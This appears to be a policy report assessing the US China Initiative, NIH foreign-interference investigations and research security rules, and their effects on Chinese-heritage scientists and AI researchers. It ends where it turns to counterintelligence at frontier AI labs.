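The government kept no reliable count of China Initiative cases, so reporters at MIT Technology Review built a database in 2021. They explained in The China Project's *Inside the DOJ's China Initiative with the MIT Technology Review* (2021) that they started from the Justice Department's press releases, looked up the court papers, and added cases that officials had acknowledged but not listed. The press releases did not always match the court papers. The reporters found 77 cases with more than 150 defendants. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and only 19 of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by then, but that share is a poor measure of how many cases were weak, because many cases were still pending and some defendants were hackers in China whom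 no US court was likely to try.

Kim's study covers a longer period and a more uniform offence. He collected 190 cases under the Economic Espionage Act, with 276 defendants, and inferred the defendants' ethnicity from their names. People of Chinese descent made up 16% of defendants until 2008 and a majority from 2009. The change came under President Obama, almost ten years before the China Initiative, so the initiative cannot have caused it.

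Kim classed a defendant as possibly innocent if a court acquitted them, if prosecutors dropped every charge or if the only conviction was for something like lying to investigators. This category included 25% of defendants of Chinese descent, 11% of those with Western names and 33% of Asian defendants whom he took to be US citizens. Half of the convicted defendants with Western names avoided prison, compared with 20% of those of Chinese descent. The Justice Department issued press releases about 83% of defendants with Chinese names and 51% of those with Western ones, which may have made Chinese theft look more dominant than it was.

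Kim goes too far in his summary when he describes "possibly innocent" defendants as "falsely accused". He acknowledges elsewhere in the study that prosecutors may drop a sound case because a judge excludes key evidence. He also could not control for the value of what each person took, so the longer sentences might reflect more serious thefts.

*Racial Profiling under the Economic Espionage Act*, a brief from Stanford SCCEI, a research centre on China's economy, describes a larger sample of 384 individual defendants from 1996 to 2021. The researchers used an outcome test. If prosecutors charge one group on weaker evidence than others, that group's cases should fail more often. Defendants with Chinese names faced 2.6 more counts on average but were 13.2% more likely to be acquitted or have their cases dismissed. US citizenship made no statistically significant difference to how prosecutors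 treated them.

This is reasonable evidence of overcharging, but it does not prove prejudice. A case that depends on an agreement with a company in Shanghai is harder to prove than one between two Ohio firms, because the witnesses and documents are abroad. Ellis adds that intelligence agencies often refuse to let prosecutors use classified evidence. Both obstacles would make cases involving China fail more often even if prosecutors were entirely fair, but they would not excuse bringing a case that prosecutors could not prove with the evidence they were allowed to use.

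To justify its focus on China, the department claimed that about 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and that around 60% of trade secret cases had some connection with China. In Kim's data, only 46% of defendants allegedly stole for anyone in China, and 42% allegedly did so for an American person or firm. MIT Technology Review noted how far the 46% fell below the official figures. The figures differ partly because a case can have a connection with China without alleging that the theft was for anyone there, and because the 80% covers only economic espionage, a charge that only 31 of Kim's 276 defendants faced.

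### Why the department ended it

Matthew Olsen, who took over the department's National Security Division in late 2021, reviewed the programme and ended it on 23 February 2022. In his speech *Countering Nation-State Threats* (Olsen, 2022), he said he believed that "genuine national security concerns", not bias, had driven the cases. But he accepted that by grouping cases under China's name, the department had "helped give rise to a harmful perception" that it applied a lower standard to people with Chinese ties. He also worried that the grant cases were frightening scientists.

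The department kept prosecuting Chinese espionage, but as part of a strategy that also covered Russia, Iran and North Korea, and it changed how it handled academics. Olsen's division would supervise those cases and weigh the evidence of intent, the importance of the omission, and any connection to national or economic security. Scientists who voluntarily corrected an omission and settled the matter with their funding agency would have a good argument against prosecution. Chen's case might well have failed such a review before his arrest.

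Ellis rejects the charge of racial profiling more firmly than Olsen did. He argues that the defendants were mostly of Chinese heritage because China's services and talent plans target people of Chinese heritage, much as investigations of the Irish Republican Army would have caught many Irish Americans. That can explain much of the imbalance among people accused of spying. It is less convincing for the grant cases, because a scientist with ties to Germany or Israel can also commit the offence of failing to declare a foreign post. To rule out bias, the department would have to show that it pursued those scientists as readily, and it has not published that comparison.

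### The NIH investigations

The NIH ran a separate campaign that received less attention than the China Initiative but ended more careers. In late 2018 it began writing to universities about scientists whose grant documents did not match their publications. The publications often named a Chinese employer or funder. The NIH did not prosecute anyone, but it could withhold grant money, and universities forced many of the scientists out of their jobs.

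*Brief Summary of NIH Foreign Interference Cases* (Valdez, Runko and colleagues, 2026) gives the NIH's own figures up to 12 June 2026. The agency had received allegations about 721 scientists and contacted the institutions of 273. Of those 273, 122 resigned or lost their jobs and 179 came off their NIH grants. China was the country of concern in 89% of cases, and 74% of the scientists were Asian.

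| How the case began | Cases | Serious violation found | Scientist dismissed or resigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH staff's own checks | 135 | 110 (81%) | 47 (35%) |
| Self-disclosure | 85 | 75 (88%) | 46 (54%) |
| FBI referral | 53 | 51 (96%) | 29 (55%) |
| All | 273 | 236 (86%) | 122 (45%) |

A "serious violation" in these figures means failing to disclose a grant, a talent-plan award, a patent, a shareholding or another financial conflict. About half of the scientists had an undisclosed talent-plan award. None of the categories covers stealing data or passing on secrets. Only three of the 273 cases led to a criminal conviction: Zheng's, Lieber's and that of Xiao-Jiang Li, an Emory University professor who pleaded guilty to filing a false tax return. The government also secured $39.6 million in repayments in 55 cases, 49 of them without help from the Justice Department.

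Michael Lauer, who ran the NIH campaign, took the high rate of violations as proof that the agency had written to universities only when its suspicions were well founded. When he defended the campaign in Science's *Pall of Suspicion* (2023), universities had failed to find supporting evidence in only 14 of 246 cases. But the universities were hardly independent judges. Brian Strahl, a department head at the University of North Carolina, recalled being told that the university could lose all its NIH grants, worth nearly $1 billion, unless it removed the biochemist Yue Xiong. Administrators gave Xiong 48 hours to resign or be fired, and he never saw a list of specific allegations.

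One scientist did get an independent hearing. The NIH told the University of Connecticut that Li Wang, a liver researcher, had a post at a Chinese university and a Chinese grant. The university first concluded that she had no such post and that the grant belonged to a different Li Wang. After Lauer pressed it to look again and the FBI gave it search terms, it reversed its conclusion and decided to dismiss her. Her union contract entitled her to outside arbitration, and in 2021 the arbitrator ordered the university to pay her $1.4 million, finding that it had "relied on false evidence". Her case shows that a university could confirm a false allegation, though it does not show that the other findings were wrong. Most of the scientists had no access to an arbitrator.

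The NIH has since acknowledged the "difficult climate" that its investigations created, without apologizing, according to NextShark's *NIH acknowledges ‘difficult climate’ for Asian scientists created by China Initiative*. The campaign has slowed but not ended. *Brief Summary of NIH Foreign Interference Cases* (Valdez, Runko and colleagues, 2025) counts 263 cases by March 2025, only ten more than 15 months earlier.

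### Fear, departures and lost output

Researchers have tried to measure how the investigations affected people who were never targets. In the best-known survey, published in PNAS in 2023, Yu Xie and colleagues questioned 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at US universities between December 2021 and March 2022, around the time the initiative ended. They found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 61% had thought about leaving the country, and 45% of those who had held federal grants now avoided applying for them. Still, 89% wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

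The survey shows that fear was common among those who answered, but answering was voluntary, and worried people had more reason to do it. There was also no earlier survey to compare it with, so it cannot separate the effects of the initiative from those of the NIH letters, the pandemic or the rise in attacks on Asian Americans.

Xie and colleagues also tracked departures, using the addresses scientists gave on their papers. About 900 scientists of Chinese descent left the United States in 2010 and about 2,600 in 2021, and the rise quickened after 2018. These figures measure actual departures, not just fears, but they do not show why scientists left. The number of Chinese scientists who could leave had grown since 2010, Chinese universities were offering better jobs, and the pandemic kept many families apart. The timing fits the view that the investigations pushed some scientists out, but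 it does not show how many.

Wuyuan Lu, a protein chemist at the University of Maryland, spent more than a year and a half answering NIH questions about Chinese collaborations that his institute had praised in its newsletters. He had sometimes thought of going home to care for his parents, but Robert Gallo, the institute's director, had talked him out of it. Lu resigned in 2020 and is now a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai. ProPublica's *The Trump Administration Drove Him Back to China* describes another scientist who returned and invented a fast coronavirus test there. Steven Pei, a physicist who had led a Chinese American advocacy group, told ProPublica that China's recruitment had been unsuccessful and that "now we help them do what they cannot do on their own".

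A 2024 PNAS study by Ruixue Jia and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of the NIH's campaign. It compared US life scientists who had worked with colleagues in China before the investigations with similar scientists who had worked with colleagues in other countries. The first group's output fell behind after 2018, more clearly in citations than in the number of papers. The comparison controls for anything that affected all international research equally, such as a general fall in travel, but not for things that affected only work with China, including the trade war, the Justice Department's prosecutions and China's unusually long border closure. The result is therefore better read as the effect of the overall deterioration in scientific relations from 2018 than of the NIH's letters alone.

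None of these studies measured the effect on AI researchers. It is probably in the same direction, since American AI research also depends on people born in China, but its size may differ. AI researchers at companies do not need federal grants, so a problem with a disclosure form cannot end their careers in the same way. But they are easier to lose, because Chinese companies can offer them computing power and higher salaries than most Chinese universities could offer a biologist.

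### Deterrence and disclosure

Ellis credits the programme with 16 prosecutions for economic espionage or trade secret theft and 12 cases of fraud on universities or grant-makers. He also points to the convictions of Lieber and of Xu Yanjun, Ji Chaoqun's handler. In December 2021 a jury found that Lieber had lied about a Chinese contract that paid him up to $50,000 a month and had hidden the income from the tax authorities. He had carried some of the money out of China in $100 bills. Lieber is not of Chinese descent, and his conduct is hard to explain as confusion about a form.

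These were real successes, but several did not need a special programme. Prosecutors charged Xu before the initiative began, and they had been bringing trade secret cases under the same law since 1996. The initiative made such cases a higher priority, which Ellis thinks matters because prosecutors in 93 regional offices take their cue from Washington.

He also argues that it deterred people, and at least one of its leaders wanted it to. Andrew Lelling, whose office in Massachusetts charged both Lieber and Chen, was pleased that the NIH letters had caused alarm. Kim quotes him as saying "you want a little bit of fear out there". No one has measured whether thefts fell. Neither Chenguang Gong nor Linwei Ding was noticeably deterred. While the programme was running, Gong kept applying to talent plans and Ding began talking to a recruiter in China. Two cases prove little, but the men's behaviour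 makes sense, because a professor's arrest over a grant form gives an engineer in a company much less reason to worry about his own risk than it gives other professors.

The claim about disclosure has better support. Ellis says US universities reported more than $6.5 billion in previously unreported foreign funding, although he gives the Education Department and Congress part of the credit. Self-disclosures rose from 20 of the 158 NIH cases opened in 2018 and 2019 to 65 of the 115 opened since. People became more careful about foreign ties, and disclosure lets funders judge conflicts of interest they would otherwise not know about.

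In the same figures, scientists in self-disclosed cases left their jobs about as often as those the FBI had referred, and considerably more often than those NIH staff had found on their own. The self-disclosed category probably includes universities that reported their own employees, so it does not prove that coming forward was a mistake, but a scientist deciding whether to correct an old form could easily conclude that it would be. Olsen's promise of leniency gave scientists a better reason to come forward, but it applied only to criminal charges and could not protect their jobs.

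### Two Chinese companies in court

Prosecutions of companies with state backing have gone badly too. When the department launched the initiative in 2018, it announced charges against Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-owned chip maker, over secrets belonging to the American memory company Micron. Jinhua's Taiwanese partner, UMC, pleaded guilty in 2020, paid $60 million and agreed to help the prosecution. But in February 2024, after a trial without a jury, a judge found Jinhua not guilty because prosecutors had failed to prove that it misappropriated Micron's data, according to The Star's *Chinese chip maker cleared in US criminal case* (2024).

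The much older case against the Pangang Group began in 2012, when prosecutors charged the state-owned company over the DuPont process that Walter Liew had sold it under contracts worth about $28 million. This was the first prosecution of a Chinese state-owned enterprise under the Economic Espionage Act. Pangang argued for years that the government had not properly delivered the summons, and won often enough that the federal courts changed the rule in 2016. It then claimed the immunity of a foreign government, which an appeals court rejected in 2021 and again in 2025, according to Sidley.

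The trial finally began on 7 July 2026. Six days later the government asked the judge to dismiss the case "with prejudice", which bars it from bringing the charges again, and she agreed the same day. The department gave no reason. It had recently disclosed FBI interview notes that it had earlier said did not exist. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *David Ryan Quoted in MLex on DOJ’s Midtrial Dismissal* (2026) reports that Ryan, a lawyer at the firm, called this "a pretty significant unforced error". But he cautioned against assuming that the notes explain the dismissal, and he saw no sign of a wider retreat from such cases.

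The government's 14 years of work produced two immunity rulings that still stand, so a company cannot escape prosecution just because the Chinese state owns it. But prosecutors convicted Liew within three years of indicting him in California and never convicted his customer. Criminal law works best against someone the police can arrest and whose computer they can search. It does much less to the company or official in China who benefits.

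### Proposals to bring it back

Republicans in Congress have tried to restore the programme. In September 2024 the House of Representatives voted 237 to 180 for a bill to set up a "CCP (Chinese Communist Party) Initiative" in the Justice Department, but the bill did not become law.

The same disagreement ran through a hearing of the House Select Committee on China on 25 June 2026, reported in *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026). David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, described a "highly strategic, highly accelerated and multifaceted effort" to steal Western secrets. He listed academic collaboration, hacking and human spies among its methods. John Yang, who leads the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, asked for "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer".

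Shedd could be right about the size of China's effort, and Yang could be right that suspecting everyone of Chinese descent is a bad way to respond. Their main conflict is over academic collaboration. If it is part of one campaign of theft, a professor's undeclared post in Wuhan is worth investigating for its own sake, but if it is mostly ordinary science, the post is a matter for the university unless something else points to spying. The initiative's record supports Yang on this. Its university cases produced convictions for false statements and tax offences, while the thefts it proved were mostly from companies and hospitals. Olsen's three tests of intent, importance and connection with security fairly describe the targeted approach Yang wants.

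Those tests guide decisions about charges, but much of the harm comes earlier. Two days before the hearing, the defence lawyer Robert Fisher told an online panel that the country was "clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0" and described a "large uptick" in federal and state investigations of researchers with links to China, most of which had not led to charges (Seth, 2026, *China Initiative 2.0*). *Trump's crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say* (Samson, 2026) reports that others who share his view believe the Trump administration has quietly rebuilt the programme without its name. Fisher represents people under investigation, so he sees an unrepresentative sample of researchers and has a professional interest in how the public views them, but no official count exists to check his account against. Some of his clients have had their homes searched and others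 have been stopped at the border. If prosecutors never charge them, they will not appear in any database of defendants like Kim's, and the proportion of failed cases will look lower than it is.

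## Vetting and monitoring researchers

Research security rules aim to keep foreign governments from misusing research. Unlike prosecution, which follows a suspected theft, they apply when a scientist asks for a grant, a visa or access to a laboratory. Congress and federal agencies have added many such rules. *Actions Taken to Address Foreign Security Threats, Undue Foreign Interference* (2026), a summary by the Association of American Universities, lists them over eleven pages. Nearly all of them cover publicly funded research, so most do not apply to a private AI company without federal grants, though export controls do.

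### Who checks what, and when

National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), which President Trump issued in January 2021, told federal agencies to protect the research they fund from foreign interference, partly by finding out who else was paying the scientists. Applicants now list their posts and sources of support, foreign and domestic, on common forms. By February 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF), the NIH, NASA and the departments of Defense, Energy and Agriculture had adopted them. The standard questions address one weakness of the China Initiative's grant cases, which was that the old forms were vague.

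The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 added a training requirement and a ban on "malign" talent recruitment programs. Under the Act, a program is malign if it is backed by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or by an institution on a government list, and involves something improper, such as handing over an employer's intellectual property or hiding the arrangement. The ban does not cover ordinary joint papers or conference visits.

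| When | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| In the year before applying | Researcher | Completes research security training |
| On applying | Researcher | Declares posts and funding, and certifies that they belong to no malign talent plan |
| On applying | University | Certifies that its researchers have had the training |
| Before the award | Funding agency | Looks for undeclared ties and judges the project's risk |
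| During the award | Funding agency | Rechecks disclosures; NSF also wants the talent-plan certificate every year |
| Every year | University | Tells NSF of support worth $50,000 or more from countries of concern |
| On a regular schedule | University | Tells the Education Department of foreign gifts and contracts above $250,000 |

The Energy Department was the first to require the training, in May 2025, and NASA followed in August 2026. Agencies differ more in how they review risks. Since October 2025, NSF has assessed proposals and existing awards for undisclosed ties, according to North Dakota State University's guide *Federal Implementation of Research Security Policies*. NSF is also phasing in a fuller review of national security risks that began with a pilot on quantum research. The Pentagon has reviewed the basic research it funds since 2023. Energy Department officials check for risks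 before and after an award and can demand safeguards or refuse funding, according to GovCIO Media's *Federal Research Agencies Tighten Safeguards Against Foreign Interference*. The NIH now makes separate awards to foreign partners instead of letting American universities pass money on to them, so it can see where the money goes.

In 2024 NSF committed $67 million over five years to the SECURE Center, which shares information about risks with universities and gives them training material. The center advises universities but does not enforce rules. Its most practical contribution so far may be a single course accepted by all five agencies that require training, so researchers don't have to take a separate course for each agency.

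NSPM-33 requires universities that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research money to certify that they run a security programme covering computers, foreign travel, training and export controls. The White House science office issued guidelines in July 2024 (OSTP, 2024), but in February 2026 universities were still waiting for the agencies' certification rules and for the final standards on cybersecurity and travel. JD Supra's *Are You Tracking the Right NSPM-33 Research Security Program Deadline* warns that deadlines differ by agency and that an inaccurate certificate could expose a university to the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money it paid because of false statements.

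The system depends heavily on what researchers declare. Agencies can compare a researcher's disclosure form with the funders and employers named in their papers, which is how the NIH found many of its cases. They are much less likely to notice a payment that appears in no paper, or to question an obscure funder like the China General Technology Research Institute.

### Stricter measures, by status

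| Measure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Visa bar on graduate students and researchers with ties to Chinese military technology | In force since 2020 |
| Revoking Chinese students' visas more widely | Announced in May 2025; the president later said they were welcome |
| Ban on Chinese citizens at the three nuclear weapons laboratories | In force, with waivers |
| Extra review for sensitive work at the other 14 Energy Department laboratories | In force |
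| Pentagon ban on research with companies it lists as Chinese military companies | In force |
| NSF ban on research with listed institutions | Proposed, for fiscal year 2027 |
| The same ban for all federal research funding | Proposed, in a bill |
| Ban on Chinese citizens at all 17 laboratories | Proposed, in the senators' letter and the GATE Act |
| An earlier version of that ban, in the 2025 defence act | Dropped |

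### Bans on listed institutions

NSF announced its plan on 8 July 2026. Under NSF's *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*, the agency would not fund research with institutions on several US government lists, or with their employees. The leading scientists on a project could not hold a post at a listed institution or accept its money. They and their universities would have to certify this when applying. SEJ's *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*, quoting the journal Science, reports that the lists cover nearly all Chinese research institutions.

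*US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that until then NSF had decided case by case. The agency changed its policy because it judged that safeguards could not sufficiently reduce the risk of working with these institutions, and that matching the Pentagon's rules would reduce paperwork. In the state-run Science and Technology Daily, *NSF涉华实体禁令严重损害中美科技合作* (Hu Dingkun, 2026) objected that officials had drawn up the lists for other purposes. The Commerce Department's list restricts exports, and export rules do not cover published basic research. The Pentagon's list keeps companies out of the military supply chain. The newspaper has an obvious interest, but the objection is sound within limits. A university's place on an export list justifies close scrutiny of a joint project on radar, but it is a poor reason to forbid one on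 earthquakes.

The plan does have one advantage over a nationality test. It would bar an American employed by a listed Chinese university from joining a project, but not a Chinese student at Berkeley with no such tie. *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that NSF had dropped some of its most controversial grant proposals by December, but that research groups were still asking it to change this one. A bill in Congress, the Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act, would extend a similar ban to every federal funder.

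### The national laboratories

Three of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, work on nuclear weapons. The 2025 defence act bars citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of these three. The energy secretary or the head of the nuclear weapons agency can waive the ban for an individual, but must certify to Congress that the waiver serves national security.

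At the other 14, a Chinese citizen can still get access under the Department of Energy's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026), an order dated 31 March. The laboratory first compares the proposed work with a matrix of sensitive technologies. If the work is not restricted, counter-intelligence staff search government records on the applicant, and a US citizen with authority at the site can then approve access. If it is restricted, the department's local head must agree to proceed, the laboratory must explain how the visit benefits the United States, and an under secretary decides after further vetting. Approval lasts at most two years, compared with four for citizens of most other countries doing less sensitive work.

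Two exemptions weaken the order. Researchers who book time on the department's shared facilities at these 14 laboratories are exempt from the sensitive-technology review, even though those facilities include some of the world's fastest supercomputers. The order also exempts dual citizens of the United States and another country. That is legally prudent, but Chenguang Gong, who stole the missile-detection secrets, was a citizen of both the United States and China.

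Eleven Republican senators want to replace this review with a ban. They wrote to the department on 13 January 2026 about the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to use the laboratories for AI research (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton, Senators to Wright*, 2026). The senators wrote that the department had approved access for about 3,200 Chinese nationals in fiscal year 2024, not counting permanent residents. They gave three reasons why vetting could not work: counter-intelligence staff had too many applicants to check, China hides people's ties to the Communist Party, and the Chinese government could compel even a scientist without such ties to hand over what they had learned.

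The first reason is the easiest to test and fix. If the department has too few vetters, it can hire more or admit fewer people to restricted work. The second reason, concealment, is a real problem, but a ban on Chinese citizens does not address concealed ties among naturalised Americans. The third reason comes from the National Intelligence Law, which makes compulsion possible but is not evidence of how often it happens. The senators nevertheless wrote of Chinese nationals "who will turn everything they know over to the CCP", although their own phrase "can be compelled" supports only a possibility. They named no case of theft from a laboratory.

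Cotton and Senator Mike Lee wrote again in June. According to the Office of Senator Mike Lee (2026), Chinese nationals made about 1,900 short visits in fiscal year 2025, held about 1,300 long-term research assignments and filled about 2,100 jobs. They also used the shared facilities more than 5,000 times, in person or remotely. The senators were right to ask who supervises the remote users, since the department's order is most lenient for those facilities.

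Their bill, the GATE Act, has been before the Senate since March 2025, and they say Democrats are blocking it in committee. A House version followed in August 2026. It would bar citizens of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba from all 17 laboratories, including people who already have approval, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026). The energy secretary could grant waivers but would have to tell Congress about each within 30 days. Han reported that Paul Dabbar, a former under secretary for science at the department, similarly proposed a default ban with exceptions to a Senate committee.

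Congress has already rejected a ban on this scale once. In 2024, then-Senator Marco Rubio proposed limits at every laboratory. The department warned of a "significant impact" on its work, according to the American Institute of Physics, and the final act closed only the weapons sites. Divyansh Kaushik, a policy analyst who has testified to the Senate energy committee, accepts the senators' reading of the intelligence law but not their remedy. *Written Testimony of Dr. Divyansh Kaushik* calls for tighter laboratory security without targeting people by ethnicity, and describes the laboratories' appeal to foreign scientists as an advantage that China lacks.

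### Visas

The main visa rule is Proclamation 10043, which President Trump signed in May 2020 and President Biden kept. It bars Chinese citizens from entering on student or exchange visas for graduate study or research if they have studied at, worked for or received funding from an institution that supports "military-civil fusion", China's policy of using civilian technology for the armed forces. Undergraduates are exempt. The State Department revoked more than 1,000 visas under the proclamation in the first few months. The rule remains in force until a president ends it.

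In May 2025 Rubio, by then secretary of state, went much further, announcing that the department would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students. He singled out those with Communist Party connections or in "critical fields", but did not define either group. Within weeks, after trade talks with Beijing, President Trump said Chinese students were welcome. In August he spoke of admitting 600,000 of them, leaving prospective students unable to know which statement to believe.

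A visa check lets a government screen people before they have seen anything, and a consular officer can rely on classified intelligence without having to prove it in court. This is hard on applicants, who seldom learn the detailed reasons for a refusal and can rarely get a court to review it. The 2020 rule can also exclude someone for choosing a particular university at 18, whatever they studied there.

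### An illustrative screening example

Suppose that 20 of 100,000 researchers are collectors. These numbers are invented, but one in 5,000 is higher than the rate implied by the known cases, even if students were responsible for all of them. Suppose also that a check catches 80% of the collectors and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would find 16 collectors, miss four and flag about 1,000 innocent people, so fewer than 2% of the people flagged would be collectors. At a week per person, investigating everyone flagged would take one investigator about 20 years.

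This test is good by ordinary standards, but it has the same problem as the distillation detectors because innocent researchers outnumber collectors 5,000 to one.

To compare this with a test of nationality, suppose also that 20,000 of the researchers are Chinese citizens, including 14 of the 20 collectors. The other six collectors are 30 percent of the total, which is close to Nowrasteh's finding that about a third of the people who spied for China were born outside China.

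| Check | Collectors flagged | Others flagged | Collectors as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| General check of everyone | 16 | 1,000 | 1.6% |
| Chinese citizenship alone | 14 | 19,986 | 0.07% |
| General check of Chinese citizens only | 11 | 200 | 5% |
| A rare kind of conduct, seen in 60% of collectors and 0.05% of others | 12 | 50 | 19% |
| Two commoner kinds together, each seen in 60% of collectors and 1% of others | 7 | 10 | 42% |

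Nationality alone is almost useless for identifying collectors. Using it to decide whom to check raises the share of true alarms from 1.6% to 5%, which is the best statistical case for doing so. But this approach misses nine of the 20 collectors and gives recruiters a reason to look for people with other passports.

Monitoring conduct works better than the general check only when honest researchers rarely behave in the same way. If 1% of them made unusually large downloads, an alarm based on downloads alone would be slightly worse than the general check. An alarm works better when it relies on a rare sign, or on two signs together, such as an unusual download by someone with an undeclared post in China. The last row is calculated as if the two signs were unrelated among honest researchers. That is optimistic, because a scientist about to change jobs may copy files and acquire a new post in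 the same month.

Warning signs are also useful only to the extent that they indicate actual theft. The NIH's checks found many undisclosed ties but led to no conviction for stealing research. A collector who copies as carefully as Linwei Ding did, or who remembers what he reads, may show no sign at all. Conduct is still a fairer basis for suspicion than birthplace, because a researcher can explain a download but has no control over where he was born.

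### Discrimination law and export controls

US law treats national origin, meaning where a person or their ancestors came from, differently from citizenship. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers with 15 or more staff from discriminating by national origin. Title VI forbids it in programmes that receive federal money, which protects students at almost every research university. A laboratory that ran extra checks on every employee with a Chinese surname would therefore break the law, even if its managers feared espionage. Title VII makes an exception for jobs that legally require a security clearance the applicant does not have.

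Federal law protects citizenship more narrowly than national origin. The Supreme Court held in 1973 that Title VII does not ban a citizenship requirement unless it is a cover for national-origin discrimination. But the Immigration and Nationality Act forbids most employers to prefer citizens over refugees or, in most cases, recent permanent residents, except where a law, regulation or government contract requires it. The Act does not give researchers on temporary visas this protection, although an employer who accepted French visa holders and refused Chinese ones would risk a national-origin claim. The federal government has more freedom than employers because courts usually defer to Congress and the president on immigration and national security. Congress can therefore bar Chinese citizens from Los Alamos, which a university cannot do in its own chemistry department.

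Export controls sometimes require employers to treat researchers differently by nationality. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. A chip company may need a licence before a Chinese engineer on a work visa can open a design file that a French colleague can read freely. The rule exempts permanent residents and refugees. It also exempts basic research that scientists intend to publish, so most university AI work needs no licence.

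Employers can face legal claims when they apply this rule too broadly. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that its export checks had placed extra demands on non-citizen hires, including permanent residents. The lawful method is to determine who needs a particular controlled file and whether that person needs a licence to see it. This takes longer than applying a blanket rule about citizenship, but it restricts only the people and files the law covers.

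### Money, delay and lost collaboration

The best-known cost estimate comes from the Council on Governmental Relations (COGR, 2022), an association of research institutions. It surveyed its members on the disclosure rules alone and projected first-year costs of more than $100,000 for a small institution and more than $400,000 for a medium or large one. The total "could well exceed $50 million", and much of it would recur every year. A separate COGR survey of 25 institutions covered security rules as well as disclosure and found that the average cost per institution could exceed $250,000 a year. At that average, the 220 largest recipients of federal research money would together spend $55 million a year. Most of the 25 were universities with medical centres, so the true average may be lower.

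The costs are modest even by the estimates of COGR, which represents the institutions that pay them. The federal government spends roughly $60 billion a year on university research, about a thousand times as much. The expense is harder on smaller universities because the government limits what it pays towards overheads. A speaker at a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Assessing Research Security Efforts in Higher Education* (2025) put the resulting shortfall at around 15 percentage points for institutions with less than $50 million in federal grants. These institutions have to cover the shortfall from other income.

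The harm from delays is harder to estimate. The Energy Department recommends that laboratories submit a foreign visitor's details 45 days ahead when a records check is required before the visit, and restricted work also needs an under secretary's signature. The wait is a nuisance for a two-year post, but it may lead the host of a three-week experiment to invite someone else.

Joint papers by American and Chinese scientists fell by 20% between 2017 and 2024, according to a Quincy Institute report that Hu Dingkun cites. The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, blames a wave of security measures. The pandemic and China's own restrictions must account for some of the fall. The NSF ban would probably reduce joint papers further, and universities may turn down even permitted projects because they have to sign the certificate and would be penalised for mistakes.

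### The AI researchers at stake

American AI research relies unusually heavily on people from China. In 2019, 27% of the leading AI researchers at US institutions had earned their first degree in China, and 31% in the United States. By 2022 the Chinese share was 38%, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Both years' figures come from the Paulson Institute, which counted authors at NeurIPS, a top AI conference. The counts cover only researchers who publish, so they may not describe the staff of frontier AI labs today.

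Most of these researchers have stayed. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study, traced the 100 researchers in the 2019 sample who had first degrees from China and were working or studying at US institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. About half of the 87 worked for companies, and most of the others were professors. The 87 stayed through the China Initiative, the pandemic and long visa delays, which suggests that people with established careers are hard to drive away.

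The study is much less informative about people who have not yet come to the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang see signs in admittedly limited data that more of China's best graduates now stay in China. Between 2019 and 2022, the share of leading researchers working at Chinese institutions rose from 11% to 28%, while the American share fell from 59% to 42%. Stricter visa rules would do most of their damage among students who can still choose where to go.

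More recently, the Hoover Institution (2026) studied 356 researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers. Of the 271 whose careers it could trace, 53.5% had never worked or studied outside China. Among those who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China. The 70.3% figure is consistent with Carnegie's 87%, because people who write papers for a Chinese company are bound to include many who returned to China. The 80 authors who had spent time at a US institution were the most cited group, and most of them are now in China.

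Opponents of exclusion argue that it sends expertise to China. A scientist who loses a visa or a laboratory post takes home everything they have learned, legally and without being recruited by an intelligence officer. This loss could outweigh the benefit of screening. In the screening example, the check catches 16 collectors and wrongly flags 1,000 researchers. If one in 20 of those researchers left for China, the country would gain 50 experts.

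Supporters of a ban can reply that the United States trained these people. Yang Zhilin earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and later founded Moonshot AI in China, one of the companies that US agencies accuse of distilling American models. He is one of ten returnees in the Carnegie Endowment's sample of 100 researchers. The ten include two company founders and five professors, so their number understates what China gained. But a rule that kept out all 100 would also have deprived American institutions of the 87 who stayed. It also would not have stopped most of DeepSeek's traceable researchers, who trained entirely in China and whom no American visa officer or laboratory had the chance to vet.

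## Joint safeguards between government and AI companies

Most research security rules do not cover frontier AI labs, and the labs have no general legal duty to obtain security clearances for their staff. If a lab takes on classified work, the employees on that contract need clearances, but the colleagues who train its best commercial model usually do not. Several proposals would have the labs and the intelligence agencies work more closely together, and they differ mainly in what each side would have to give up.

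### Private companies with assets that states want

In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, his 2026 testimony to the House intelligence committee, David Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute think tank, contrasted AI labs with the Manhattan Project. Much of the country's most sensitive technology used to sit in government laboratories, military sites and a fairly compact defence industry. But AI lab employees travel, change jobs, publish research and work with outside contractors and cloud providers. Feith thinks this openness helps American innovation but also gives foreign intelligence services many ways to gain access.

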